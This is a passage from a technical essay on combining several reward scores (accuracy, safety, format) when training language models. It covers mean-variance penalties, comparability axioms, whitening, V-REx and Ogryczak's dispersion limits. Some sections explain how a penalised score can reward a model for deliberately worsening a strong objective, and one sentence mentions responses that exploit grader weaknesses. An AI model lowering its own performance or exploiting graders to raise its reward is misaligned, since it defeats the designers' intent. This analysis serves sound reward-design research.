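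Williamson and Menon's arguments for positive homogeneity and translation invariance both start from a change to the loss function. All groups share one loss function, so any change affects them alike, and a loss of 0.3 means the same for each group. But different graders score accuracy and safety, so someone can change the scale or zero point of one without changing the other.

Here are two responses, P and Q, with accuracy listed first and safety second. The score is the mean minus half the standard deviation, which for two objectives equals the mean minus a quarter of the gap between the two values.

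| Accuracy scale | P | Q | Means of P and Q | Scores of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.85) | 0.6 and 0.675 | **0.6** and 0.5875 |
| Every score doubled | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.85) | 0.9 and 0.925 | 0.75 and **0.8875** |
| 0.3 added to every score | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.85) | 0.75 and 0.825 | 0.675 and **0.8125** |

The plain mean ranks Q above P in every row. The penalised score ranks P higher on the original scale and Q higher on the other two, although neither response has changed. A designer who uses a weighted sum can undo the doubling by halving the weight on accuracy. Halving the weight does not work with a dispersion penalty, because the penalty subtracts one objective's score directly from another's.

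Translation invariance does not help in the last row, because it covers only a shift of every entry by the same amount, and what counts as the same amount depends on the units. For example, the lower of accuracy and safety is translation invariant when both run from 0 to 1. If safety is instead recorded from 0 to 10 and the designer's preferences stay the same, the aggregator becomes the lower of accuracy and safety/10. Adding 0.1 to both scores then raises it by 0.1 if accuracy is the lower term, but by only 0.01 if safety/10 is. The aggregator is no longer translation invariant even though the preferences have not changed, so translation invariance is a property of an aggregator together with a choice of units.

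Zero points are also a practical problem. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) shows that a reward is identifiable only up to a constant for each prompt. Training moves probability between responses to the same prompt, so with a single reward, adding a constant to all of their rewards does not change which policy is best. But if accuracy and safety come from two separately learned reward models, each has its own arbitrary constant, and the gap between the two scores depends on both. GDPO's z-normalisation removes these constants, and Montero and colleagues normalise before aggregating because objectives differ in scale and sparsity. The new unit is one standard deviation among the sampled responses, which does not reflect how much safety a gain in accuracy is worth.

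### Which comparisons permit which aggregators

Economists faced this problem when they asked how to combine the utilities of different people. Their answer was that a rule should give the same ranking after any change of scale that leaves the meaningful comparisons intact. Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), showed that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem survives if utilities have numerical scales but nobody can compare them between people. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) worked out what becomes possible when some comparisons are allowed. The results also assume that an improvement for everyone counts as an improvement and that the ranking of two options depends only on their utilities. With objectives in place of people, they read:

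| What one can compare across objectives | Changes of scale that must not matter | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate unit and zero for each objective | Follow one objective and ignore the rest |
| Sizes of gains | A separate zero for each, one common unit | Weighted sums, or the plain sum under symmetry |
| Levels | Any increasing transformation, the same for all | Under symmetry, the score at one fixed rank, such as the lowest |
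| Levels and sizes of gains | One common unit and one common zero | The mean plus a positively homogeneous function of the deviations from the mean |

As the second row shows, shifting an objective's zero point doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks two responses, because the shift changes both totals by the same amount. Dispersion penalties belong in the last row, which requires the most comparability. CVaR and the mean minus a small enough multiple of the standard deviation also belong there.

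The variance penalty can change its ranking even when every score is multiplied by the same number. Compare a response worth (0.9, 0.3) with one worth (0.5, 0.5), at λ = 1. The first has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, so it scores 0.51 and ranks above the second, which scores 0.5. If both graders mark out of ten instead, the first has a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, so it scores −3 and ranks below the second, which scores 5. A designer has to divide λ by ten to restore the ranking, and SoftMin needs the same adjustment to k. Positive homogeneity is therefore better justified for rewards than in finance, because multiplying every reward score by ten may only change the units.

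The Nash product, which multiplies the scores, allows each objective its own unit if the zeros are fixed and all scores are positive. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) cites a 1979 result by Kaneko and Nakamura that it is the only rule satisfying scale invariance, symmetry and two further axioms. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that designers need not tune the relative scales of the rewards. In the example with P and Q, Q has the higher product, 0.425 to 0.36, and doubling every accuracy score doubles both products, so the ranking stays the same. But if one subtracts 0.4 from every accuracy score, P wins by 0.12 to 0.085. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero, which a learned reward does not have.

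### One criterion counted twice

Group sizes affect both the weights in the average and how much of each group falls in the worst-off part of the population. Suppose the groups with the four losses from the CVaR example make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the population, with the smallest group worst off. The average loss over the worst half of the population is then 0.32, compared with 0.45 when the groups are weighted equally. Weighting by population share also keeps the result the same if a group of 1,000 people is split into two groups of 500 with the same average loss, because each gets half the original weight. Equal weights don't have this property, and Williamson and Menon's own formula for training on data weights all groups equally.

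A list of objectives has no population behind it. Take the response worth 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on safety, and let a designer split one of the criteria into two that measure nearly the same thing, such as "avoids harm" and "gives no dangerous advice":

| Criteria | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safety | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy split in two | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
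| Safety split in two | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

A response that scores 0.5 on every objective stays at 0.5 in every row. It loses in the first two rows and wins in the third, so the length of the safety section in a grading rubric can decide which response training reinforces. The lowest score is 0.3 in every row, and only aggregators that ignore how often a value occurs are unaffected by duplicates in this way. If the designer recognises the copies and divides the original weight of one half between them, the mean and variance return to 0.6 and 0.09.

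Crossing sex and race solves the problem of overlap between groups of people, because each person falls into exactly one combination. Objectives such as "helpful" and "complete" can't be separated this way because they overlap within the same response.

Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *GEOMA*, try to correct for the overlap statistically. They argue that GDPO puts each reward on a common scale but then treats the rewards as unrelated, so it counts redundant objectives twice. Conflicting rewards, such as conciseness and correctness, cause a different distortion, because the rewards vary most along the trade-off between them and that direction dominates training. GEOMA first applies covariance sphering, also called whitening, which transforms the reward vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then combines the coordinates with an aggregator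 such as Nash welfare or SoftMin. Gupta and colleagues report better results than GDPO on mathematical reasoning and tool calling. In mathematics, accuracy was 1.5% higher on average, with 1.5 times the token efficiency. These results are for both steps together, so they don't show how much whitening contributes.

Whitening can amplify small disagreements between near-copies. Take two rewards with a correlation of 0.98, each rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The symmetric form of whitening divides their average by √1.98, or about 1.41, and half their difference by √0.02, or about 0.14. This shrinks the shared signal, as intended, but makes the disagreement about seven times larger. A response with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 comes out at 1.35 and −0.07. It was well above average on both rewards but is now slightly below average on the second, and an aggregator like SoftMin would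 treat that as a weakness. If a designer instead adds the whitened rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second original reward gets a coefficient of −0.35, so training pushes it down.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the exact condition for such a reversal with two rewards. One occurred in its experiments, when training on two nearly identical rewards lowered the one with the lighter weight. In tool calling with three or four correlated rewards, whitening reached a higher training reward than GDPO in every run. Accuracy on held-out tasks was no higher, and with four rewards it was about 0.03 lower, though that figure rests on two runs. With two rewards, GDPO did better. These results are less favourable than GEOMA's on the same kind of task, but the method adds the whitened rewards with fixed weights, whereas GEOMA can use a non-linear aggregator.

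Correlation is also an unreliable sign of duplication. It depends on the responses a model produces, so two criteria with different meanings can be correlated for a while. If a model's careful answers are both more accurate and safer than its careless ones, whitening discounts the shared part of the two rewards as though accuracy and safety were one requirement. Dividing a weight between true copies avoids that mistake, but someone has to read the criteria and judge which ones are copies.

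## Mean minus variance: when an improvement lowers the score

A variance penalty depends on the units of the rewards and on how finely a designer divides the criteria. It also has a defect that remains when both are settled: raising one reward and leaving the rest alone can lower the score. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, illustrate it with two gambles on four equally likely outcomes. Here they are as two responses scored on four objectives, with λ = 1:

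| | Rewards | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original response | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Improved response | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.75 | 2.1875 | 0.5625 |

The improved response is as good as the original on three objectives and better on the fourth, but its score is less than half as high. The extra point adds 0.25 to the mean and 0.9375 to the variance.

### Which axioms the formula satisfies

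The aggregator is A(r) = mean(r) − λ Var(r), where Var(r) is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean and λ is positive.

| Property | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Yes | Swapping two rewards changes neither the mean nor the variance |
| Translation invariance | Yes | Adding c to every reward raises the mean by c and leaves the variance alone |
| Concavity | Yes | Mixing two reward vectors never gives more than the average of their variances |
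| Monotonicity | No | See the example above |
| Positive homogeneity | No | Doubling every reward doubles the mean and quadruples the variance |
| Superadditivity | No | Adding two vectors that are high on the same objectives produces extra variance |

Two identities account for concavity and superadditivity. For a mixture with shares t and 1 − t,

A(tr + (1−t)s) = tA(r) + (1−t)A(s) + λt(1−t) Var(r − s),

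and the last term is never negative. For a sum,

A(r + s) = A(r) + A(s) − 2λ Cov(r, s),

where the covariance Cov(r, s) is positive if the two responses tend to do well on the same objectives. Superadditivity therefore fails for any two responses with similar strengths.

Mean minus variance is not monotone, so its negative is not even a convex risk measure. Its concavity does not guarantee monotonicity, because a concave function can rise to a peak and then fall.

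### The slope in one objective

To find the peak, raise r_j slightly and hold the other rewards fixed. The mean rises at the rate 1/m. The variance changes at the rate (2/m)(r_j − mean). (The shift in the mean has no first-order effect on the variance, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero.) The slope of the score is therefore

(1/m)(1 − 2λ(r_j − mean)).

The slope of the score with respect to r_j is negative when r_j exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is half a point at λ = 1. The original response has a mean of 2.5, so its third reward is exactly at the threshold and its fourth is one point above it. The slopes for the four rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

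These slopes always add up to one, because raising every reward by the same amount raises the score by that amount. They are in effect the weights that training gives the objectives at this response, and the fourth objective's weight is negative. With the other rewards fixed at 1, 2 and 3, the best value for the fourth is about 2.67, so a model that has reached 4 can raise its score by reducing that reward.

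The penalty favours raising low rewards over lowering high ones. If the lowest reward goes from 1 to 2, the score rises by 0.8125. If the highest goes from 4 to 3, it rises by only 0.3125. But the second change may be much easier for a model to learn, because almost any model can make its formatting worse, while fixing a reasoning error takes ability the model may not have.

### How large λ can be

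If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no reward can exceed the mean by more than (m − 1)/m. This happens when one objective scores 1 and all the others score 0. The slope is never negative if 2λ(m − 1)/m ≤ 1, which gives

λ ≤ m/(2(m − 1)).

Pass-or-fail criteria allow a larger λ, because the score only has to be higher after a full step from 0 to 1. Going from k passes to k + 1 changes it by

(1/m)(1 − λ(m − 2k − 1)/m).

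The limit on λ is tightest for the first pass, because that pass makes previously equal results uneven. Setting k = 0 gives λ ≤ m/(m − 1).

| Number of objectives | Limit for graded rewards | Limit for pass-or-fail criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Very many | 0.5 | 1 |

Take ten pass-or-fail criteria and λ = 2, which is above the limit:

| Criteria passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
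|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

A response that passes one criterion scores below a response that passes none, and passing five only ties with passing none. This would be a serious problem for a weak model at the start of training, which would need to pass six criteria in a single response to score higher than if it had failed them all.

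A λ between the two limits is safe only if the graders give no partial credit. At λ = 1, a response that passes one of the ten criteria and scores zero on the rest gets 0.01. With half credit on that criterion instead of a full pass, the response gets a higher score, 0.0275.

The limits also shrink as the range of the rewards grows, so with scores from 0 to 10, both are ten times smaller. Z-normalised rewards have a wide range too. In a group of eight responses, a response gets 2.65 on a criterion if it is the only one to pass and −2.65 if it is the only one to fail. For four objectives, the limit that covers this whole range is about 0.13.

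Keeping λ below the limit makes the formula monotone, but the penalty is then too weak to make safety a requirement. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so with four objectives and λ = 0.67 the penalty never exceeds 0.17. A response that scores 1 on three objectives and 0 on safety still gets about 0.62 overall, more than a response that scores 0.6 on all four.

### Why finance tolerated the flaw

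Mean-variance analysis goes back to a 1952 paper by the economist Harry Markowitz, and investors have used it ever since. Maccheroni and colleagues attribute its success to its "analytical tractability and clear intuitive meaning". There is also a case in which the formula is exactly right. Suppose an investor's utility from wealth x is −exp(−ax), where a > 0 measures risk aversion, and suppose wealth X is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². A standard result for the normal distribution gives

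E[exp(−aX)] = exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2).

A certain amount c is worth as much to the investor as the gamble if exp(−ac) equals this expression. Taking logarithms and dividing by −a gives

c = μ − (a/2)σ²,

which is "mean minus λ variance" with λ = a/2. Exponential utility always rises with wealth, so this investor can never prefer less money to more.

The example of the two gambles cannot arise when X and Y are jointly normal. If X is never below Y, then X − Y is a normal variable that is never negative, so it must be constant. X is therefore Y plus a fixed amount of cash, and it scores higher by translation invariance.

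A list of four rewards is not normally distributed, and an improvement usually raises one entry instead of shifting them all. The exponential formula still works for such a list, because it is SoftMin with k = a. At k = 2 (λ = 1), SoftMin gives the original response 1.6206 and the improved one 1.6215. The gain is tiny because the fourth reward was already the highest. Montero and colleagues also consider an explicit variance penalty, which can be seen as an approximation to SoftMin that is accurate only when the rewards are close together.

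The flaw also stays hidden in other market models. *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation* (Černý, 2019) discusses when an investor can give money away without making a portfolio less efficient by the mean-variance standard. Earlier work had found this impossible in some markets with continuous trading, including a standard model with lognormal prices. In such markets, the best strategy never reaches the outcomes where more money lowers the score. Those results depend on the investor's ability to keep adjusting the portfolio, but the scores of a finished response can't be adjusted.

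The flaw can badly distort a single investment decision. Maccheroni and colleagues consider a risky asset that returns between 0.97 and 1.05 for each unit invested, alongside a safe asset that returns 1. At λ = 5, an investor with the best mean-variance portfolio borrows money to put 2.08 times their wealth into the risky asset. If the asset's best possible return rises from 1.05 to 1.10 and its returns in all other states stay the same, the investor puts in only 1.36 times their wealth. If the best return rises to 3, that figure drops to 0.06.

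### Repairing the formula by discarding reward

An investor who has too much money in one state, by the formula's standard, could throw some of it away. The repair builds this option into the score. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean–Variance Preferences*, describe it as setting aside a non-negative amount so that the remaining wealth scores as high as possible. For rewards, the repaired aggregator is

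A*(r) = the highest value of A(s) over all vectors s with s_j ≤ r_j for every j.

This must be monotone, since a better response can always be cut down to a worse one. The cutting happens only in calculating the score, and the actual response stays the same.

Maccheroni and colleagues prove that the best way to discard is to cap the high entries at a common level κ. The cap satisfies

the average of max(κ − r_j, 0) = 1/(2λ).

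For the original response at λ = 1, the shortfalls below κ must average 0.5, so the four add up to 2. This holds at κ = 2.5, where they are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The capped vector is (1, 2, 2.5, 2.5), with a mean of 2, a variance of 0.375 and a score of 1.625. The improved response has the same cap and the same capped vector, so it also scores 1.625. The improvement no longer lowers the score, but it doesn't raise it. If no reward exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), the repair leaves the score unchanged.

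The cap also has an interpretation in terms of weights. For both the original formula and the repaired one, the score is the lowest value, over weights w that sum to one, of

w_1 r_1 + ... + w_m r_m + (m(w_1² + ... + w_m²) − 1)/(4λ).

The last term penalises departures from equal weights. Unlike the original formula, the repaired one does not allow negative weights. At (1, 2, 3, 4), the minimising weights change from 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 to 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The repaired score is therefore monotone, translation invariant and concave, as required for the counterpart of a convex risk measure. In the published version of the paper, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) describe it as the best monotone approximation to the mean-variance formula.

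In the portfolio example, an investor using the repaired measure cuts the risky share from 2.08 to 1.84 when the best return rises to 1.10, and keeps it at 1.84 if the best return rises further.

In training, a tie between the original and the improved response means that nothing pushes the model toward the better one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, a paper first released in 2024, raise the same objection for investors: anyone who faced this choice repeatedly would always take the better gamble. Their solution requires each weight to be at least ζ/m, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case ζ is the same for every entry. The cap then satisfies

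the average of max(κ − r_j, 0) = (1 − ζ)/(2λ),

and any reward above the cap still counts, at the rate ζ. With ζ = 0.2, the cap in the example falls to 2.3:

| Aggregator at λ = 1 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | 1.25 | 0.5625 |
| Repaired by capping | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Strictly monotone, ζ = 0.2 | 1.735 | 1.785 |

As ζ approaches 1, the score approaches the plain mean. Raising ζ therefore restores some of the compensation between objectives that the penalty was supposed to prevent. Wang and colleagues let ζ differ between states, so a designer could set a higher minimum weight for safety than for format, although the score would then no longer treat the objectives symmetrically.

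### V-REx: raising low losses on purpose

One training method uses a variance penalty even though it can make good results worse, and its inventors regard this as a benefit. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, want a model to work in environments it has not seen in training. They measure its average loss R_e in each of m training environments. Their method, V-REx, minimises

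R_1 + ... + R_m + β Var(R_1, ..., R_m).

Dividing the V-REx objective by m gives the mean loss plus λ times the variance, with λ = β/m. Because these are losses, the slope changes sign at the low end, so training raises any loss that is more than m/(2β) below the mean. With two environments and β = 100, this threshold is only 0.01. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also observe that the method can switch from reducing the loss to increasing it in environments where the loss is low. A model can therefore lower the V-REx objective partly by doing worse in the environments where it does best, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. They also propose a minimax version that explicitly gives negative weights to every environment except the worst.

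Their reason is that a very low loss can be evidence of a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, a model has to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. A digit's colour indicates the right class 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Its shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in all three environments. A model that relies on colour does well in training, but better in one environment than in the other. Equalising the losses makes the model rely on shape instead of colour.

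| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst environment's loss | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |

V-REx loses about 16 points in training and gains more than 50 in the test, but some results in this comparison come from settings tuned on the test data. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments, on the DomainBed benchmark suite, the advantage disappeared. V-REx reached 52.1% on its version of Colored MNIST, against 52.0% for the average loss. On the other three datasets, V-REx was ahead by 0.5 and 0.1 points and behind by 0.8. Qiao and Low find that methods of this kind can help in synthetic tests with noisy labels and strong shortcuts, but they find no clear evidence of a general advantage on real data.

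V-REx does poorly when some environments are inherently noisier than others. Its variance penalty treats reducible and irreducible loss the same, so it may force equally bad predictions everywhere. Objectives for a language model often differ in this way. If a hard mathematics problem keeps accuracy low whatever the model does, the model can reduce the variance only by lowering its scores for format and clarity.

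The justification for V-REx also depends on the model doing the same task in every environment, so a surprisingly good result in one of them reveals something about how the model works. Format and accuracy are different tasks, and a high format score usually just means that the response is well formatted. A high score could be a warning sign if the response exploits a weakness in the grader, but the remedy then is to correct that reward instead of penalising every high one.

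### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, find the same pattern in methods that reduce gaps between demographic groups. Many of these methods achieve equality partly by making a system less accurate for the groups it serves best. The paper's concern is with losses that don't help anyone else. The same distinction applies to responses. Leaving out a dangerous detail makes a response less helpful but safer, which is an ordinary trade-off. Levelling down makes it less helpful without improving any other objective, and a negative slope rewards that change.

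The philosopher Derek Parfit named this problem the Levelling Down Objection in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995). If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, however that happens. It would then be in one way better if the sighted lost their eyes, even though no blind person gained anything. Parfit reports that many people find this implication absurd.

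Egalitarians can answer that they also value welfare, so blinding people would still be worse overall. Parfit thinks this is not enough, because the objection is that such a change is not good in any way. Parfit (2012) gives the same reply to those he calls Moderate Egalitarians, who hold that levelling down always makes an outcome worse all things considered. He argues that a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make outcomes better even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

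The limits on λ separate two of these positions. Below the limit, "mean minus variance" is moderate in Parfit's sense. It counts unevenness as bad, but making a response worse on one objective and better on none never raises the total score. Above the limit, such a change sometimes raises the score, although Moderate Egalitarians deny that it can be better overall. Parfit's further complaint matters less in training, because only the total score affects the model.

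In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends the egalitarian view. He traces the objection to an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse or better than another unless it is worse or better for someone. He rejects the Slogan, partly because it conflicts with the idea that people should fare in proportion to what they deserve. He thinks it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, so levelling down is good in one respect because it removes that unfairness, though other ideals may well outweigh this.

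This defence does not apply to reward components, because objectives are not people. It could apply if each reward measured how well a response served a different person or group. Even then, Temkin claims only that levelling down is better in one respect, which does not justify a λ that makes it better overall.

Another argument for letting an improvement lower the score is that a polished, confident style can make a false answer more convincing, and so may make it more harmful. But a designer can penalise that combination of style and falsehood directly. A variance penalty would also mark down an accurate answer for scoring too much higher on accuracy than on style.

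Parfit suggests replacing the concern for equality with the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compares being worse off to being at high altitude, where breathing is just as hard even if nobody lives lower down. For rewards, this means adding up an increasing, concave function of each one, so that a gain in safety counts for more when safety is low, whatever the helpfulness score. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead recommend minimum rates, which require a system to perform acceptably for every group without requiring equal results. Either approach lets a designer give extra weight to a weak objective without ever lowering a response's score because it did better on a strong one.

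## Mean minus a scaled deviation: how large the penalty may be

A penalty on unevenness can be set so that an improvement never lowers the score. Some measures of dispersion meet this condition when subtracted from the mean in full, while others must first be multiplied by a small coefficient. The operations researcher Ogryczak (2000), in *Inequality measures and equitable approaches to location problems*, began to work out the limits for a planner who decides where to build public facilities. The planner has a list of each client's distance to the nearest facility. Like a response's rewards, these distances are certain and all apply at once.

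### Equitable dominance

Ogryczak asks a rule for ranking lists to respect three principles, given here for gains:

- **Pareto improvement:** raising one entry and lowering none makes the list better.
- **Symmetry:** rearranging the entries makes no difference.
- **The Pigou-Dalton principle**, named after two economists: moving an amount from a better-off entry to a worse-off one makes the list better, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

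One list equitably dominates another if a series of such changes leads from the worse list to the better one. To test for this, sort each list from the lowest entry upwards and compare the running totals:

| Response | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every objective | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 on every objective | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

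The response worth 0.7 throughout dominates the lopsided one, because its totals are never lower and some are higher. The response worth 0.6 throughout has two totals higher than the lopsided one's and two lower, so neither dominates, and aggregators that satisfy all three principles can rank them differently.

*Inequality Measures and Equitable Locations* (Ogryczak, 2005) equates equitable dominance with second-order stochastic dominance, a relation used in finance. It holds between two gambles when every risk-averse investor who prefers more money to less ranks them the same way. So if we apply the same increasing, concave function to each reward in a vector and add the results, the sum respects equitable dominance. Parfit's Priority View ranks outcomes by a sum of this kind, so it respects equitable dominance too.

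The Pigou-Dalton principle requires a stronger assumption for reward components than for clients. Clients' distances share a unit, but moving 0.1 from helpfulness to safety makes sense only if the two scales are comparable. Even then, a designer may not want the principle, because it counts a drop in safety from 0.9 to 0.7 as an improvement if format rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A designer who rejects the principle can still use the limits below, because monotonicity alone gives the same limits.

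### Why inequality cannot be a separate criterion

A planner can avoid choosing a coefficient by treating the mean and the inequality as two criteria and discarding only those options that another option beats on both, but this can keep an option that is worse for everyone. Ogryczak's *Bicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* gives an example with two services and two possible allocations, worth (0, 0) and (2, 8). The allocation (2, 8) is better for both services, but it does not beat (0, 0) on both criteria, because (0, 0) has an inequality of zero on any dispersion measure. The rule therefore keeps (0, 0).

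The earlier location paper has a less obvious example. Ten clients live along a line at positions 0, 4, 5, 6, 8, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 28, and the planner can build two facilities. Minimising the Gini coefficient, which divides the inequality of the distances by their mean, puts the facilities at the two ends of the line. The average distance is then 6.1 and the longest is 11, compared with 2.3 and 9 if the facilities were at 5 and 19. The end points still have the lower Gini coefficient, 0.34 against 0.56, because most clients are far from a facility and their distances differ less relative to the mean. Equitable dominance rules out the end points, but a check for Pareto improvements would not, since the clients at 0 and 28 prefer them.

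Ogryczak's remedy keeps two criteria but replaces the inequality measure with the mean minus α times that measure. With the standard deviation and α = 1, (2, 8) scores 5 − 3 = 2 on the new criterion and (0, 0) scores 0, so (0, 0) is worse on both criteria. The remedy works only if the new criterion never falls when the list improves, which limits how large α can be.

### The condition and its proof

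Let D be a dispersion measure that is symmetric, convex, positively homogeneous and translation invariant. Translation invariance here means that a common shift leaves D unchanged. Ogryczak's theorem concerns the aggregator A(r) = mean(r) − αD(r). It respects equitable dominance if, for every list r,

αD(r) ≤ mean(r) − min(r).

The right-hand side is the largest shortfall below the mean. The proof takes four steps:

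1. By homogeneity and convexity, D(r + s) = 2D((r + s)/2) ≤ D(r) + D(s). The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so A(r + s) ≥ A(r) + A(s).
2. An improved response has rewards r + g, where the gains g are zero or positive. Its score is therefore at least A(r) + A(g).
3. The condition, applied to g, gives A(g) ≥ mean(g) − (mean(g) − min(g)) = min(g), which is not negative. So A(r + g) ≥ A(r), and the aggregator is monotone.
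4. A Pigou-Dalton transfer produces a mixture of the original list and the same list with two entries swapped. For example, moving 2 from the better-off entry turns (8, 2) into (6, 4), which is two thirds of (8, 2) plus one third of (2, 8). By symmetry, the swapped list has the same score as the original, and by concavity the mixture scores at least as much.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose the lowest reward in r is b. Then r is at least as good on every objective as a response whose reward is b on every objective. That response has no dispersion, so its score is b. A monotone aggregator must therefore give r a score of at least b, and rearranging mean(r) − αD(r) ≥ b gives the condition. So a penalty of this kind keeps the aggregator monotone exactly when it never pushes the score below the lowest reward.

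Rockafellar and colleagues call this condition lower range dominance in their work on deviations in finance. They use it to help determine which deviation measures correspond to coherent risk measures. An aggregator that meets the condition is the counterpart of a coherent risk measure.

### The permitted coefficients

The table lists Ogryczak's coefficients for m equally weighted entries. The last column shows the lopsided response's score under each coefficient, where its entries are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The even response, which has the same mean, scores 0.7 in every row.

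| Dispersion measure | Largest coefficient | Lopsided response |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum semideviation: the largest shortfall below the mean | 1 | 0.10 |
| Standard semideviation: the root of the average squared shortfall | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mean semideviation: the average shortfall | 1 | 0.55 |
| Mean absolute difference: half the average gap over all pairs | 1 | 0.55 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the mean | 0.5 | 0.55 |
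| Standard deviation | 1/√(m − 1) | 0.50 |
| Maximum absolute deviation from the mean | 1/(m − 1) | 0.50 |
| Maximum difference between two entries | 1/m | 0.50 |

Subtracting the maximum semideviation from the mean leaves the lowest reward, so maximin is the harshest aggregator that the condition allows. Ogryczak adds in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation* that a larger coefficient would fail on some problem. For a fixed number of objectives m, a few of the limits can be higher. The exact limit for the mean semideviation is m/(m − 1), which is 2 for two objectives and approaches 1 as m grows.

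The table leaves out variance and semivariance, which averages the squared shortfalls below the mean, because they are not positively homogeneous. They grow faster than the largest shortfall when all rewards are scaled up, so large enough rewards break the condition whatever the coefficient. With coefficient 1, semivariance gives (0, 1) a score of 0.375, which is correctly above the score of 0 for (0, 0). But (0, 10) has a mean of 5 and a semivariance of 12.5, so it scores −7.5. Counting only shortfalls does not prevent this, because raising the high reward also raises the mean and leaves the low reward further below it. Unlike the limits on λ for the variance, the coefficients in the table hold for rewards of any size, including z-normalised ones.

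Even within these limits, some reasonable compromises cannot be reached. In another of Ogryczak's examples, three possible sites are at distances (10, 17), (12.8, 16) and (15, 15) from two clients. Smaller distances are better, so the planner minimises the mean plus λ times the inequality. If inequality is measured by the mean absolute difference, (12.8, 16) beats (15, 15) only if λ is below 0.75, and beats (10, 17) only if λ is above about 0.95. So no λ selects (12.8, 16), although neither of the other sites equitably dominates it. Weighted sums have the same weakness, and a dispersion penalty does not remove it entirely.

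### The standard deviation and the number of objectives

To derive the limit for the standard deviation σ, subtract the lowest reward from every reward. The results x_1, ..., x_m are zero or positive, and their mean is the largest shortfall, which we can call Δ. They therefore add up to mΔ. The sum of their squares cannot exceed the square of their sum, because squaring the sum adds only products that are zero or positive. So

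σ² = (x_1² + ... + x_m²)/m − Δ² ≤ m²Δ²/m − Δ² = (m − 1)Δ².

The standard deviation is therefore at most √(m − 1) times the largest shortfall, so a coefficient of 1/√(m − 1) always meets the condition.

No larger coefficient does. Take a response that scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1/m and its standard deviation is √(m − 1)/m, so its score is

(1 − α√(m − 1))/m.

This is negative as soon as α exceeds 1/√(m − 1), and a response that scores 0 on everything then ranks higher. With four objectives the limit is 0.577, and a coefficient of 1 fails:

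| Aggregator with coefficient 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0 | 0.25 − 0.433 = −0.183 |
| Mean minus standard semideviation | 0 | 0.25 − 0.217 = 0.033 |
| Mean minus mean semideviation | 0 | 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625 |

In an example from Ogryczak's 2005 report, ten clients are each 10 kilometres from a facility, so the mean plus the standard deviation is 10. If one client's distance drops to zero, the mean falls to 9 but the standard deviation rises to 3, and the total worsens to 12. The report limited the weight on the standard deviation to 1/√m, where m is the number of clients. The later papers raised the limit to 1/√(m − 1), which is one third for ten clients. At that weight, the improvement leaves the total at exactly 10.

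The standard deviation is "strong", meaning that a strict improvement always gives a strictly better score, only when the coefficient is below the limit. The later papers also list it as strong at the limit, which is incorrect. With two objectives and a coefficient of 1, which is the limit, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the lower reward, so (0, 1) and (0, 0) both score 0.

The slope of the score shows why the number of objectives matters. Raising r_j slightly changes the score at the rate

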